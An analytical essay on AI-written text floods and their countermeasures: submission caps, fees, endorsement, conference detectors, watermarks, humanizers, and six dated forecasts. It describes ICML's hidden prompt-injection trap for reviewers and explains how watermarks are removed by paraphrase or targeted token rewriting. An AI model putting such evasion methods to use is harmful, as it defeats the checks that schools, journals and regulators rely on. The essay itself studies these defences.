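The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal is informative when a good candidate can produce it more easily than a weak one. Suppose a skilled programmer needs ten minutes to write a specific reply to a job advertisement, while an unskilled one needs an hour to write an equally convincing one. For a $100 job, perhaps only the skilled programmer will bother. If a chatbot writes the reply in ten seconds, both will send one, and the employer can't tell from the replies who is skilled.

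In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small programming jobs and workers answer with a price and a short proposal. They had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and used click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before chatbots, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to finish the job.

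Freelancer.com added its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Among proposals written with it, the better-tailored ones tended to take less effort. After chatbots spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, since lower wages made up for weaker hires. These figures come from simulating a complete loss of the signal that proposals provided, and do not measure what chatbots have done to hiring.

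When a message's text no longer helped identify spam, mail providers could fall back on the sender's record. Employers tried this too. Cui, Dias and Ye, in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), found that past reviews became a better predictor of who got hired on the same site, while the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%. But newcomers have no reviews, and Galdin and Silbert estimated that workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in their ability.

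### Caps, fees and smaller rewards

*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, was one of the first publications overwhelmed by machine-written submissions. By 20 February 2023 it had received about 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month. Many of the people sending machine-written stories seemed to be following online advice about making quick money. The editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions and reopened them in March with his own filtering.

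A submission fee would probably have deterred machine-written stories. The magazine paid 12 cents a word, or $480 for a 4,000-word story. If one machine-written story in 10,000 sold, each submission would earn its sender about five cents on average, far less than a $1 fee. Clarke did not want to charge one. A dollar is little to an established author, but a beginner might have to pay it for dozens of rejected stories, and some writers abroad have no easy way to pay.

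In September 2023, Amazon instead began limiting self-publishers to three new titles a day. That still allows over a thousand books a year from one account, so the limit will affect hardly any human authors and restrains only the most extreme mass production.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before peer review, has had a much tighter cap of two papers a month per submitter. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Volunteer moderators used to restrain the occasional person who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write. arXiv introduced the cap because AI made it hard to know how much was plausible. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory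 council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors were sending many poor papers, which could delay good ones by days or weeks.

Submissions to the preprint server rose to a record 42,152 in October despite the limit of two papers per author, Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported. Because October is a day longer than September, daily submissions rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month can't show whether the cap slowed growth. But if a few prolific authors had been responsible for most of the surge, the cap should have reduced the total. Either they found a way around it or much of the growth comes from people who submit one or two papers.

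Researchers with co-authors can easily get round the cap. It covers all subjects and includes rejected papers, but it doesn't count papers that a co-author submits, as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out on Mastodon. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to take turns submitting. A group of five can therefore send ten papers a month, while someone who works alone can send two, and loses half of that if moderators wrongly reject one. Avasthi (2026) objects more broadly that the cap ties the amount of science on arXiv to its volunteers' time, when AI and lab automation let one person do honest work much faster than before. That is a fair description, since the cap counts papers without judging them, but it is less clear what else a volunteer service could have done that month.

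The conference IJCAI–ECAI closed the loophole for teams in 2026 by charging $100 for each paper if any of its authors appeared on another submission. A laboratory with thirty papers therefore has to pay, while a lone researcher with one paper does not.

Curl is a free program that many devices use to transfer data. Since 2019, its maintainers had paid people who reported security flaws, but in 2025 fewer than 5% of reports described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments in January 2026. In Herley's terms, this lowered *V*, the reward for sending junk. Honest researchers lost their payments too, though they can still report flaws. Stenberg did not object to AI itself, and had praised people who used it to find real bugs in curl.

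### Vouching for authors

In January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting an academic email address as enough proof that a new author was serious. Newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author. This resembles TrustRank, which spread trust outwards from vetted websites, and both systems put those without connections at a disadvantage. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher reports telling arXiv about a disability, asking for an accommodation and being told "we cannot make exceptions".

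Endorsement also makes penalties more effective, because someone whom arXiv has banned can't simply return under a new name. In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. According to 404 Media, the evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover chatbot offer to make changes. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quoted research-integrity experts who approved of the rule but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. The rule will mostly catch people who didn't read their own paper. Still, it is useful to know that a paper went unread, whoever wrote it, and honest authors run little risk of a wrongful ban.

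SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, began requiring an ORCID, a permanent identification number for researchers. Anyone can get one free, so it is much easier to duplicate than a personhood credential. It helps mainly when moderators look at the record attached to it. Starting in November 2025, SocArXiv also turned away most papers about AI for about three months. Cohen (2026), its director, says the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy. Because SocArXiv excluded these papers by subject, it must have turned away some good ones.

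### Detectors at scientific conferences

The large machine-learning conferences have tried three different ways of finding AI text. ICLR's was the mildest. For its 2026 conference, it ran two detectors on more than 75,000 peer reviews and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, which reviews both detectors had classified as entirely AI-generated. The chairs treated a flag as one sign of a poor review. ICLR didn't want to punish people who had used AI to express a sound judgment. Pangram separately estimated that AI had written about 21% of the reviews, and reported that its detector had not classified any human reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated.

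For papers, ICLR focused on invented references. A program looked up each reference in databases and on the web. It wrongly flagged many real references, such as those whose titles authors had translated into English, so at least three people checked each paper before the conference rejected it. An editor can prove that a reference is false, and a false reference is a fault even if a human made it up.

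NeurIPS (2026) went much further in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Its rules required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers used Pangram to classify passages of about 100 words and calculated the share of each paper that it flagged.

| Share of the paper flagged | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
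|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo papers including one above 80% | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or didn't declare it | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors could show how they wrote it |

The first three rows make up 18.4% of all submissions, and their authors normally could not appeal. The thresholds were cautious. Three of the ten papers that the organisers had ChatGPT write as a test scored below 90%. None of 159 papers from a related conference, FAccT 2022, had as much as half its text flagged, although that test used longer passages. The organisers also tested ten human-written passages that AI had proofread and lightly copy-edited, and Pangram flagged none. Karr and colleagues found that it flagged most abstracts "polished" by AI,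 but their prompt had asked for much more rewriting.

So there were probably few wholly human papers among the 178. The harder cases are authors who thought the rules allowed their use of AI. The second row also relies on evidence from outside the paper, as a mail provider does when it looks at a sender's other messages. That is reasonable for someone who sends five solo papers to one conference, but harder on a student whose co-author broke the rules in a different paper.

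ICML, a third conference, used hidden instructions instead of ordinary detectors. It placed them in papers sent to reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The instructions were invisible to a human reader but told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 795 reviews by 506 people contained the phrases. Staff checked each case by hand, and ICML rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

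This trap produces almost no false accusations, but it catches only people who give the whole file to a chatbot and paste in the answer. In an anonymous survey of 1,486 reviewers, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model anyway (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The trap caught 506 reviewers, about 3% of all 17,000. Not all 17,000 were under the ban, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the trap very likely missed most violations. It will also work less well now that it is widely known.

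Detectors are most useful where AI text is common and mistakes are easy to correct. The discussion forum LessWrong screens first posts by new users with Pangram. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) ran the detector on 1,226 passages posted there before 2020, chosen because they seemed likely to cause errors, and it flagged none. In samples of 80 posts from 2026, it flagged 74% of those by new users and 6% of those by established users. If the false positive rate were one in 400, about the highest that fits the first result, at most one in 300 flags on new users' posts would be wrong, compared with up to one in 24 on established users' posts. It therefore makes sense to apply the detector mainly to new users, though one who is wrongly flagged has nobody on the forum to vouch for them.

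### Universities and wrongful accusations

Universities face higher stakes for each error, and several have stopped using detectors. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and at the company's claimed false positive rate of 1%, about 750 papers would have been wrongly flagged. Curtin University in Australia disabled the same tool from January 2026. Many other universities kept it, including Adelphi, which the court ordered to clear Orion Newby's record.

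Newby's case was unusual mainly because his family could afford to sue. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported in 2025. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating them, and some students waited months for a result. It stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. A dismissal doesn't prove that a student was innocent, but at that rate many students are investigated needlessly.

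Some accusers haven't used a detector, so a ban on detection software wouldn't have stopped them. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' work into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written the text, and temporarily withheld grades because of its answers. ChatGPT can't recognise its own writing and often answered yes for work it hadn't produced.

Teachers are also not good at noticing AI text without help. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted fully AI-written answers to real exams, and markers missed 94% of them, Anda Bologa writes for CEPA, a think tank. A university that drops its detector and changes nothing else will therefore make fewer false accusations but let most AI-written work through.

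### Asking how the text came about

An alternative is to look at how someone produced the work. The 123 borderline authors at NeurIPS had to provide a version history showing the paper before any AI edits, right after the heaviest ones, and as submitted. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The organisers expect such records to become normal. Karr and colleagues recommend reviewing drafts and revision histories and talking to the author before imposing any penalty.

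Honest writers can easily provide a draft history if they know in advance that they need to keep one, but someone who writes in a program that doesn't save versions may have nothing to show. A cheat can fake a draft history by retyping a chatbot's essay and adding a few false starts, so it is better at clearing an innocent student than at catching a determined cheat. Retyping 1,500 words does take about 40 minutes at an ordinary typing speed, which restores a little of the effort that chatbots removed.

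Supervised writing avoids the need to detect AI text. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets American students use for handwritten exams, had risen by 80% over two years at the University of California, Berkeley. But a one-hour exam can't replace a three-week research essay, and it disadvantages students who write slowly by hand.

Oral exams test whether a student understands the work, whoever phrased it. Examining 200 students for 15 minutes each takes 50 hours of a teacher's time, before any marking. At New York University's business school, Panos Ipeirotis had an AI voice agent examine 36 students in late 2025. The exams averaged about 25 minutes and cost $15 for the whole class, but most students found them more stressful than a written exam. There are few good measurements of how much any of these methods reduces cheating. Most of the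 evidence so far concerns their cost and how students feel about them.

### Rules that ask people to say so

Under a disclosure rule, writers state how they used AI. This takes almost no effort from anyone, but it depends almost entirely on writers' honesty. FAccT has moved towards disclosure: it prohibited AI-generated text at its 2026 conference, but for 2027 authors may use it if they disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

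People often don't comply with rules on AI use. HKUST Library cites findings from 2025 that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of language model use, while only 1% of 200 randomly chosen papers disclosed any. Even if only 22% of those 200 papers had used a language model, fewer than one in twenty of those that did disclosed it. Some of the others may not have had to, since many journals exempt language editing. At ICML, 36.5% of surveyed reviewers who were allowed some AI assistance admitted at least one use that the rules forbade, so relaxing a ban doesn't guarantee that people will follow the new limits.

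Enforcement is weak too. *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (Munger, 2026) describes three papers Munger was asked to review within two months. He thought AI had written much of each, and each had a missing or incomplete disclosure. The editors told him they would do nothing about it. He relied on his own sense of AI prose, which may be wrong in a particular case, but an editor can easily follow up a missing disclosure.

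Writers also have reasons not to disclose their use of AI. *No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders, 2026) recounts how Zvezdelina Stankova, a Berkeley mathematician, used AI to edit a newspaper article about admissions tests, which the newspaper allowed. A student paper still published a detector's score of 33% for the article, and she ended up defending her editing instead of her argument. If people who follow the rules are treated this way, others will disclose less. NeurIPS set a better incentive, because it rejected a paper with 60% of its text flagged if its authors hadn't declared their use of AI, but not if they had.

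Full disclosure of AI use doesn't reduce the amount of text to read. PREreview, a site where scientists review preprints, has found both undeclared AI reviews and people who properly declare their AI use but publish many reviews very quickly (Sansing, 2026, *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*).

### Whether it should matter who wrote a text

Munger wants editors to reject papers for poor quality, whether or not AI wrote them. Editors would then not need a detector and could not wrongly accuse anyone of using AI. Google's policy on mass-produced pages follows similar reasoning. Bologa adds that an analyst may spend a week on research and then have AI rewrite the report in natural English, so a rule about wording would most affect people who work in a second language.

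ICML's experiment gives this view some support. Banning reviewers from using AI, rather than allowing them limited help from it, had almost no effect on which papers the conference accepted. But many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, which made the two groups more alike, and neither group was allowed to let AI write the whole review. The result therefore can't show that fully automated reviews would be harmless.

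The NeurIPS organisers reply that AI-written papers shift the work of checking from authors to reviewers. A human author who has struggled to put an argument into words has usually noticed some of its problems, but a reviewer reading AI prose can't tell whether anybody has. Signatories of *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, a pledge for peer reviewers, decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated, because their time is scarce and they would rather use it on papers whose authors clearly stand behind their claims. They concede that AI prose is an imperfect sign that authors don't, and they don't want detection to be the long-term solution.

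Recipients disagree partly because they handle different kinds of text. A curl maintainer can test a bug report, so it hardly matters whether a person wrote it. A teacher sets an essay to make a student practise and to find out what the student can do, and an excellent essay by a chatbot serves neither purpose. Scientific papers are harder to judge on quality alone, because someone has to read them all. ICLR needed 18,054 reviewers to write about 76,000 reviews for one conference. As long as a paper takes much longer to check than to generate, reviewers will look for a quick sign that it deserves their time, and evidence that a person wrote it is one of the few they have.

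## Which lessons carry over, and the forecasts they support

None of the four older contests passes all three tests for being settled. Email comes closest.

| Contest | Measured first | Measured later | Defence that carried most weight | Harm low and steady? | Error rates steady at steady cost? | Same measurements throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | Words in the message | Sender's record, volume, complaints | Sender reputation, tied to authenticated domains | Mostly, for bulk spam | No, the cost kept rising | No |
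| Search spam | Words on the page | Links, users' reactions, a site's purpose | Site reputation, backed by the threat of losing a ranking | No, at least for product searches | No | No |
| CAPTCHAs | Reading distorted characters | Browsing behaviour, connection, device | Behavioural signals plus a small cost per attempt | No | No | No |
| Fake reviews | Duplicated text and wording | Reviewers' histories, shared reviewers, purchases | Behavioural signals, plus proof of purchase where the site handles the sale | Unknown | Unknown | No |

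In all four contests, defenders came to rely less on the item itself because attackers could change it easily and other evidence was available. Whether AI-text detection will follow the same pattern depends on how far both conditions hold for AI text.

### How far the comparison with spam goes

In *It’s starting to look like we’ll never come up with a good …*, Tewari (2025) compares training an AI-text detector to training a spam filter. He doubts that detectors will gain a lasting upper hand, partly because a detector has to be public to be useful, which lets people test their disguises on it. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe similar contests in courts, journals, hiring and politics in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They think it unlikely that any editor or technology can keep telling human from machine writing. They expect that publications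 that want only human work will have to limit submissions to authors they trust, which is roughly how email providers came to treat senders.

Pangram's account of its own detector suggests comparing AI-text detection with recognising an author by their habits, rather than with spam filtering. A spammer both chooses a message's words and wants to get past the filter, but a chatbot's words come from a model whose developer is trying to build a helpful assistant and usually gains nothing by evading detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that models' writing habits are distinctive. Given only the text, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models.

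General models have also become good detectors without special training. In the same study, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, was right 94% of the time. One of the researchers works for Pangram, whose detector the general models matched. Better models have therefore made unaltered AI text easier to detect so far, the opposite of what the spam comparison would suggest.

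The comparison holds up better for disguised text. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 at Pangram's standard price. At the GPT-6.1 Sol rate, a student could test 100 versions of an essay for $2.70. Passing one detector doesn't guarantee passing another, but practising this way is still much cheaper than sending thousands of test emails to a Hotmail account, which supports Tewari's argument.

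Another difference is that people don't want spam, whoever wrote it, but they welcome much AI text. Schneier and Sanders see no problem with a job seeker who has a chatbot polish a cover letter, but they object to a lobbyist who uses one to write hundreds of letters and passes them off as the opinions of individual citizens. A detector would flag both, which makes a general filter against AI text unlikely and favours rules about purpose or quantity, such as Google's policy on mass-produced pages.

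It also creates opposition that spam filters never faced. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) notes that Claude's watermark upset many people, although Google seemed to have been doing something similar with Gemini. But people with nothing to hide have no reason to pay for a humanizer, so most AI text will probably stay easy to detect, even if text from the people a school most wants to catch does not.

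### When one success is enough

People who flood journals and bug trackers with AI text depend on volume, as spammers did, so caps, fees and smaller rewards should work on them. A student needs only one essay to pass. If *d* is the chance of detection, *G* is what the student gains by cheating and *L* is what they lose if caught, cheating pays on average when

(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *L*

If a detector catches 97% of cheating, a loss worth about 3% of the gain makes cheating a bad bet. If it catches 3%, roughly Pangram 3.2's rate on humanized abstracts, the loss has to be more than 32 times the gain. Expulsion may well be that bad, so even a weak detector could deter a student who weighs the risk. But the same penalty falls on anyone the detector wrongly flags, and few students know the real odds. On balance, this makes the outlook worse for schools than it was for email.

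Email providers also learn of many of their mistakes because users report the spam they missed, but nobody reports a good AI-written essay. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* couldn't estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. So detection rates outside the laboratory will probably stay uncertain.

A student's earlier essays give a school something like a sender's record, and Desai and colleagues' results suggest that models might be able to use it. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. But this depends on how much of a person's writing the model saw in training. Opus 5.5 correctly named fewer than 2% of the people it had rated as completely unfamiliar, and most students would be in that group. A school would therefore have to supply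 the earlier essays, which the study didn't test, and a chatbot may have written some of those too. For well-known writers, models may already be able to link a single document to a record, which would considerably weaken anonymous peer review.

Wrong flags also matter more than in spam filtering. Androutsopoulos and colleagues treated deleting one legitimate email as being as bad as missing 999 spam messages, and a school would presumably care at least as much about a false accusation. At that weight, at least 99.9% of flags have to be right. If one essay in ten is AI-written and the detector catches 90% of those, its false positive rate can't exceed 0.01%.

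The best detectors now have reported rates near that level on plain English text, but these are hard to confirm. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 human documents in Desai and colleagues' test, yet a detector that wrongly flags 0.03% of human documents would have about a 5% chance of doing equally well. A student's essay may also differ from anything in the test. When the stakes are high, it is therefore better to use detectors to decide where to look more closely, and to set strict thresholds even though they miss more AI text.

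### Mixed writing and marked models

A spam filter can learn from users' reports because most people agree on what spam is. Even specialists don't use the same labels for text that a person and a chatbot wrote together. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, including one set in which the model typically changed 2% of the words. Pangram's threshold for calling a text AI-assisted is higher than that, so the researchers didn't score Pangram on that set. Fable 5.2 was right about the prose in 81% of the set's documents, compared with 96.5% of the texts that AI had written from scratch.

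Watermarks have the same difficulty. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the watermark flags text Claude has only proofread, which the law exempts. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too little of the watermark to detect. Either could be true of a particular text, depending on how many words Claude changed. Search spam is the closer parallel, since two researchers who classified the same websites disagreed on a quarter of them. Disputes over mixed text will probably continue however accurate detectors become, because people disagree about which answer is correct.

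The companies that supply AI text can mark it, which gives defenders one advantage they did not have against spam. Nobody who supplied spammers with software or hijacked computers did anything similar. Email authentication is a weak precedent because companies sign their mail so that others will recognise it, while a student who copies from a chatbot wants to hide where the text came from.

The handful of banks that processed most payments for spam-advertised goods may be a better precedent. A few companies supply a large share of chatbot text, so rules for them can reach many people. But a merchant who lost a bank account needed weeks to open another, while anyone can take an afternoon to download a model that doesn't add watermarks. Watermarks should therefore improve detection of text that people copy without thinking about it, but do little against people who plan to avoid detection.

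Open-weight models create a further problem even when everyone obeys the law. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies offering the same open model, each marking its output with its own key. Anyone checking a social media post would have to ask all hundred companies.

### How past forecasts turned out

In January 2004 Bill Gates told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be solved within two years. CBS News' *Gates* (2004) reports that he discussed puzzles for senders or their computers to solve, but expected payment to dominate in the long run. Recipients would set a price for mail from strangers and charge it only if the message was unwanted. Datamation quoted a Microsoft spokesman's more modest prediction that spam would be "almost an afterthought". Spam then made up about 60% of email, and its share was rising.

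Gates's forecast failed badly if judged by the volume of spam. CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* quoted a security executive who said anyone could see this by logging into their inbox. Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* later noted that Microsoft itself put spam at 97% of all email. But Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* pointed out that whether the forecast failed depends on what "solved" means. Most users found spam tolerable by 2007, so the spokesman's version was only about a year early. Gates was further off about the method. Email providers came to identify senders, as he had hoped, but payment never caught on.

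Forecasts about AI text have had similar trouble with definitions. In 2023 Sadasivan, Soheil Feizi and colleagues expected AI writing to become harder to distinguish from human writing. By December 2026, text straight from a chatbot, which makes up most AI text, had instead become easier to distinguish. But their forecast held for text from people who try to hide their use of AI. The results with humanizers show that paraphrasing remains a serious weakness of detectors, as the researchers predicted.

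The sellers of detectors made the opposite mistake. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that well-known tools were advertised with largely unverified accuracy rates of up to 99.6%, and cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers used such tools regularly. Independent tests in 2023 had found far lower accuracy. A few products have since reached the advertised levels on unaltered English, but some other popular detectors have not. Schools were wrong to believe the advertising in 2023, even though a similar claim might be justified now.

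Even asking a chatbot whether AI wrote a text has gone from useless to reasonable. In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* was mocked for asking Claude this about a prize-winning story. An instructor in Texas had asked ChatGPT the same question about his students' work three years earlier. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was only a few months too early. Their results come from particular models and a carefully written prompt, so they don't justify trusting whatever a chatbot answers.

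Scott Aaronson's technical expectations for watermarks have held up best. In a November 2022 lecture, he said that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal, and that someone could defeat the watermark by having another AI paraphrase the text. OpenAI's tests four years later supported both points. Its detector usually found the watermark in unedited prose of that length, but rarely after synonyms had replaced a quarter of the words.

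Forecasters found it harder to predict when companies would act. The forecasting site Metaculus asked, in *Will these AI labs launch a mechanism to enable users to understand*, whether five AI companies would offer a way to check for their own models' output before July 2024. The answer was no for all five, and the 58 forecasters' combined score was slightly worse than answering 50% throughout would have earned. The Decoder (2024) reports that OpenAI confirmed in August 2024 that it had a watermark detector and called getting around it "trivial". Text watermarks got into more companies' products only because of a European law. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise …* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective way to check.

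### Current forecasts

In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke (2026) wrote in July that anyone could remove a watermark by asking a model that doesn't add one, even a weak model, to paraphrase the text. He also expected a free public checker, which would let people keep editing and rechecking the text until the watermark disappeared. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI offered their text detectors only to approved organisations, so this second method was mostly unavailable.

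Paraphrasing a text with a second model is enough to remove its watermark. If the second model also watermarks its output, the new text will carry that company's mark instead, but a small model on a laptop adds none. The United Nations University describes a more precise attack, presented in 2025, that rewrites only the words where the original model had the most choice, because those carry most of the watermark.

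Goedecke's claim is therefore right about anyone who wants to remove a watermark. Zhang and colleagues' proof supports even the strong word "always" for ordinary prose. Watermarks can still be useful because many people don't try to remove them. ICML's hidden phrases would have been even easier to delete, but 506 reviewers left them in.

Goedecke also guessed that providers would adopt Google's SynthID method. Anthropic did, while OpenAI and Mistral developed their own methods. Goedecke expected watermark-removal tools to multiply as well. According to Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, they were spreading on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

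Bergmann, writing for IBM in September, predicted that text watermarks would soon be commonplace and that most providers would probably apply them worldwide. Three weeks later, OpenAI limited its default watermark to the EU. The prediction that watermarks would become commonplace looks better. Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that the EU law's grace period for older systems ended on 2 December, and Anthropic now lists 19 Claude models that watermark text. Rijo reports that OpenAI plans to release its technology as open source, which would help smaller companies comply. But UNU notes that the EU's code of practice exempts passages under 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many product reviews and emails are shorter than that, so watermarks won't do much about fake reviews.

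Humanized text is harder to forecast, because better general models may help both humanizers and detectors. Wang and colleagues asked Jev, a general-purpose decision model, whether a person or an AI had produced each of several hundred texts. With every detector at a 5% false positive rate, Jev caught 57% of rewrites by an open-weight humanizer, while four older detectors caught 5% to 20%. That false positive rate is far too high for accusing students, and the researchers set the thresholds using the same human texts they tested. Still, the result suggests that detectors' near-total failure against humanizers in some studies may not last.

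Prediction markets don't add much. Mantic's *Will photo/video "AI detection" meaningfully exist in December 2028?* covers pictures and video, not text, and its traders disagree about what would count. One trader asks how the question should resolve if all the leading models mark their output but social media fills up with undetectable material from other models, which could also happen with text.

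### Six predictions

The six predictions below are inferences from the older contests and the state of detectors and watermarks in December 2026. None comes from a cited source, and the percentages are judgments rather than calculated values.

1. **Through the end of 2027, at least one commercial detector will catch 90% or more of unedited English AI text while wrongly flagging no more than one human text in 1,000 (85%).** This applies to texts of at least 300 words by leading models that have been available for three months. The delay matters because detectors sometimes fail on a new model until their makers retrain them, as Pangram's did with GPT-5.4. Hotmail's spam filters likewise went out of date within weeks and recovered with fresh examples. An independent test on at least 3,000 human texts in which every major detector fell short would refute the prediction. The likeliest cause would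 be a developer that trained its chatbot to write in more varied ways.

2. **No detector will catch 90% of the output of every humanizer on a public monthly leaderboard for twelve months in a row before the end of 2028 (85%).** The detector would also have to keep its false positive rate at or below 1%. When spammers padded messages with innocent words, retraining restored the filters, but spammers could then look for new words. Humanizers seem to be going the same way. Undetectable AI beat the detectors in one 2026 study and mostly failed on an October leaderboard, where another tool still got past them easily. Twelve successful months, with an outside check on false positives, would refute the prediction.

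3. **By the end of 2027, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft will all watermark text from their main chatbots by default for users in the EU (75%).** Established companies generally followed the CAN-SPAM Act and Gmail's rules for bulk senders, even though many spammers ignored the act. These five are easy to find and have a lot to lose in Europe. The main risk is that the EU postpones or weakens the duty, since it has already given older systems extra time. One of the five leaving its chatbot's ordinary long answers unmarked on that date would refute the prediction.

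4. **At the end of 2027, there will still be no public service where anyone can check a text for Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's watermarks at once (80%).** Spammers used ordinary Hotmail accounts to find out what the filter blocked, and a public watermark checker would give cheats the same opportunity. The companies also have little commercial reason to build a joint service. Anthropic says it plans to widen access to its own detector, so separate public checkers are more likely than a shared one. A shared service that required no application or approval would refute the prediction.

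5. **In December 2028, fewer than half of the ten most downloaded open-weight language models will have a text watermark that survives both replacement of the code that picks each token and ordinary further training (90%).** Hijacked computers let spammers avoid paying for computational postage, and open-weight models similarly let people avoid a provider's watermark. Developers could build marks into the models' parameters, but users would have little reason to choose a marked model over an unmarked one. Published tests showing durable watermarks in five of the ten would refute the prediction.

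6. **At the end of 2027, arXiv will still limit how much each person can submit, or will have replaced its cap with a fee or stricter identity checks (80%).** Email providers came to rely on sending limits and sender reputation because judging each message by its words wasn't enough. arXiv has even less time per item, since its moderators are volunteers. It calls the present cap a stopgap and may well change the number. The prediction would be wrong if arXiv dropped the cap and went back to relying mainly on moderators, or began using AI-text detectors instead.
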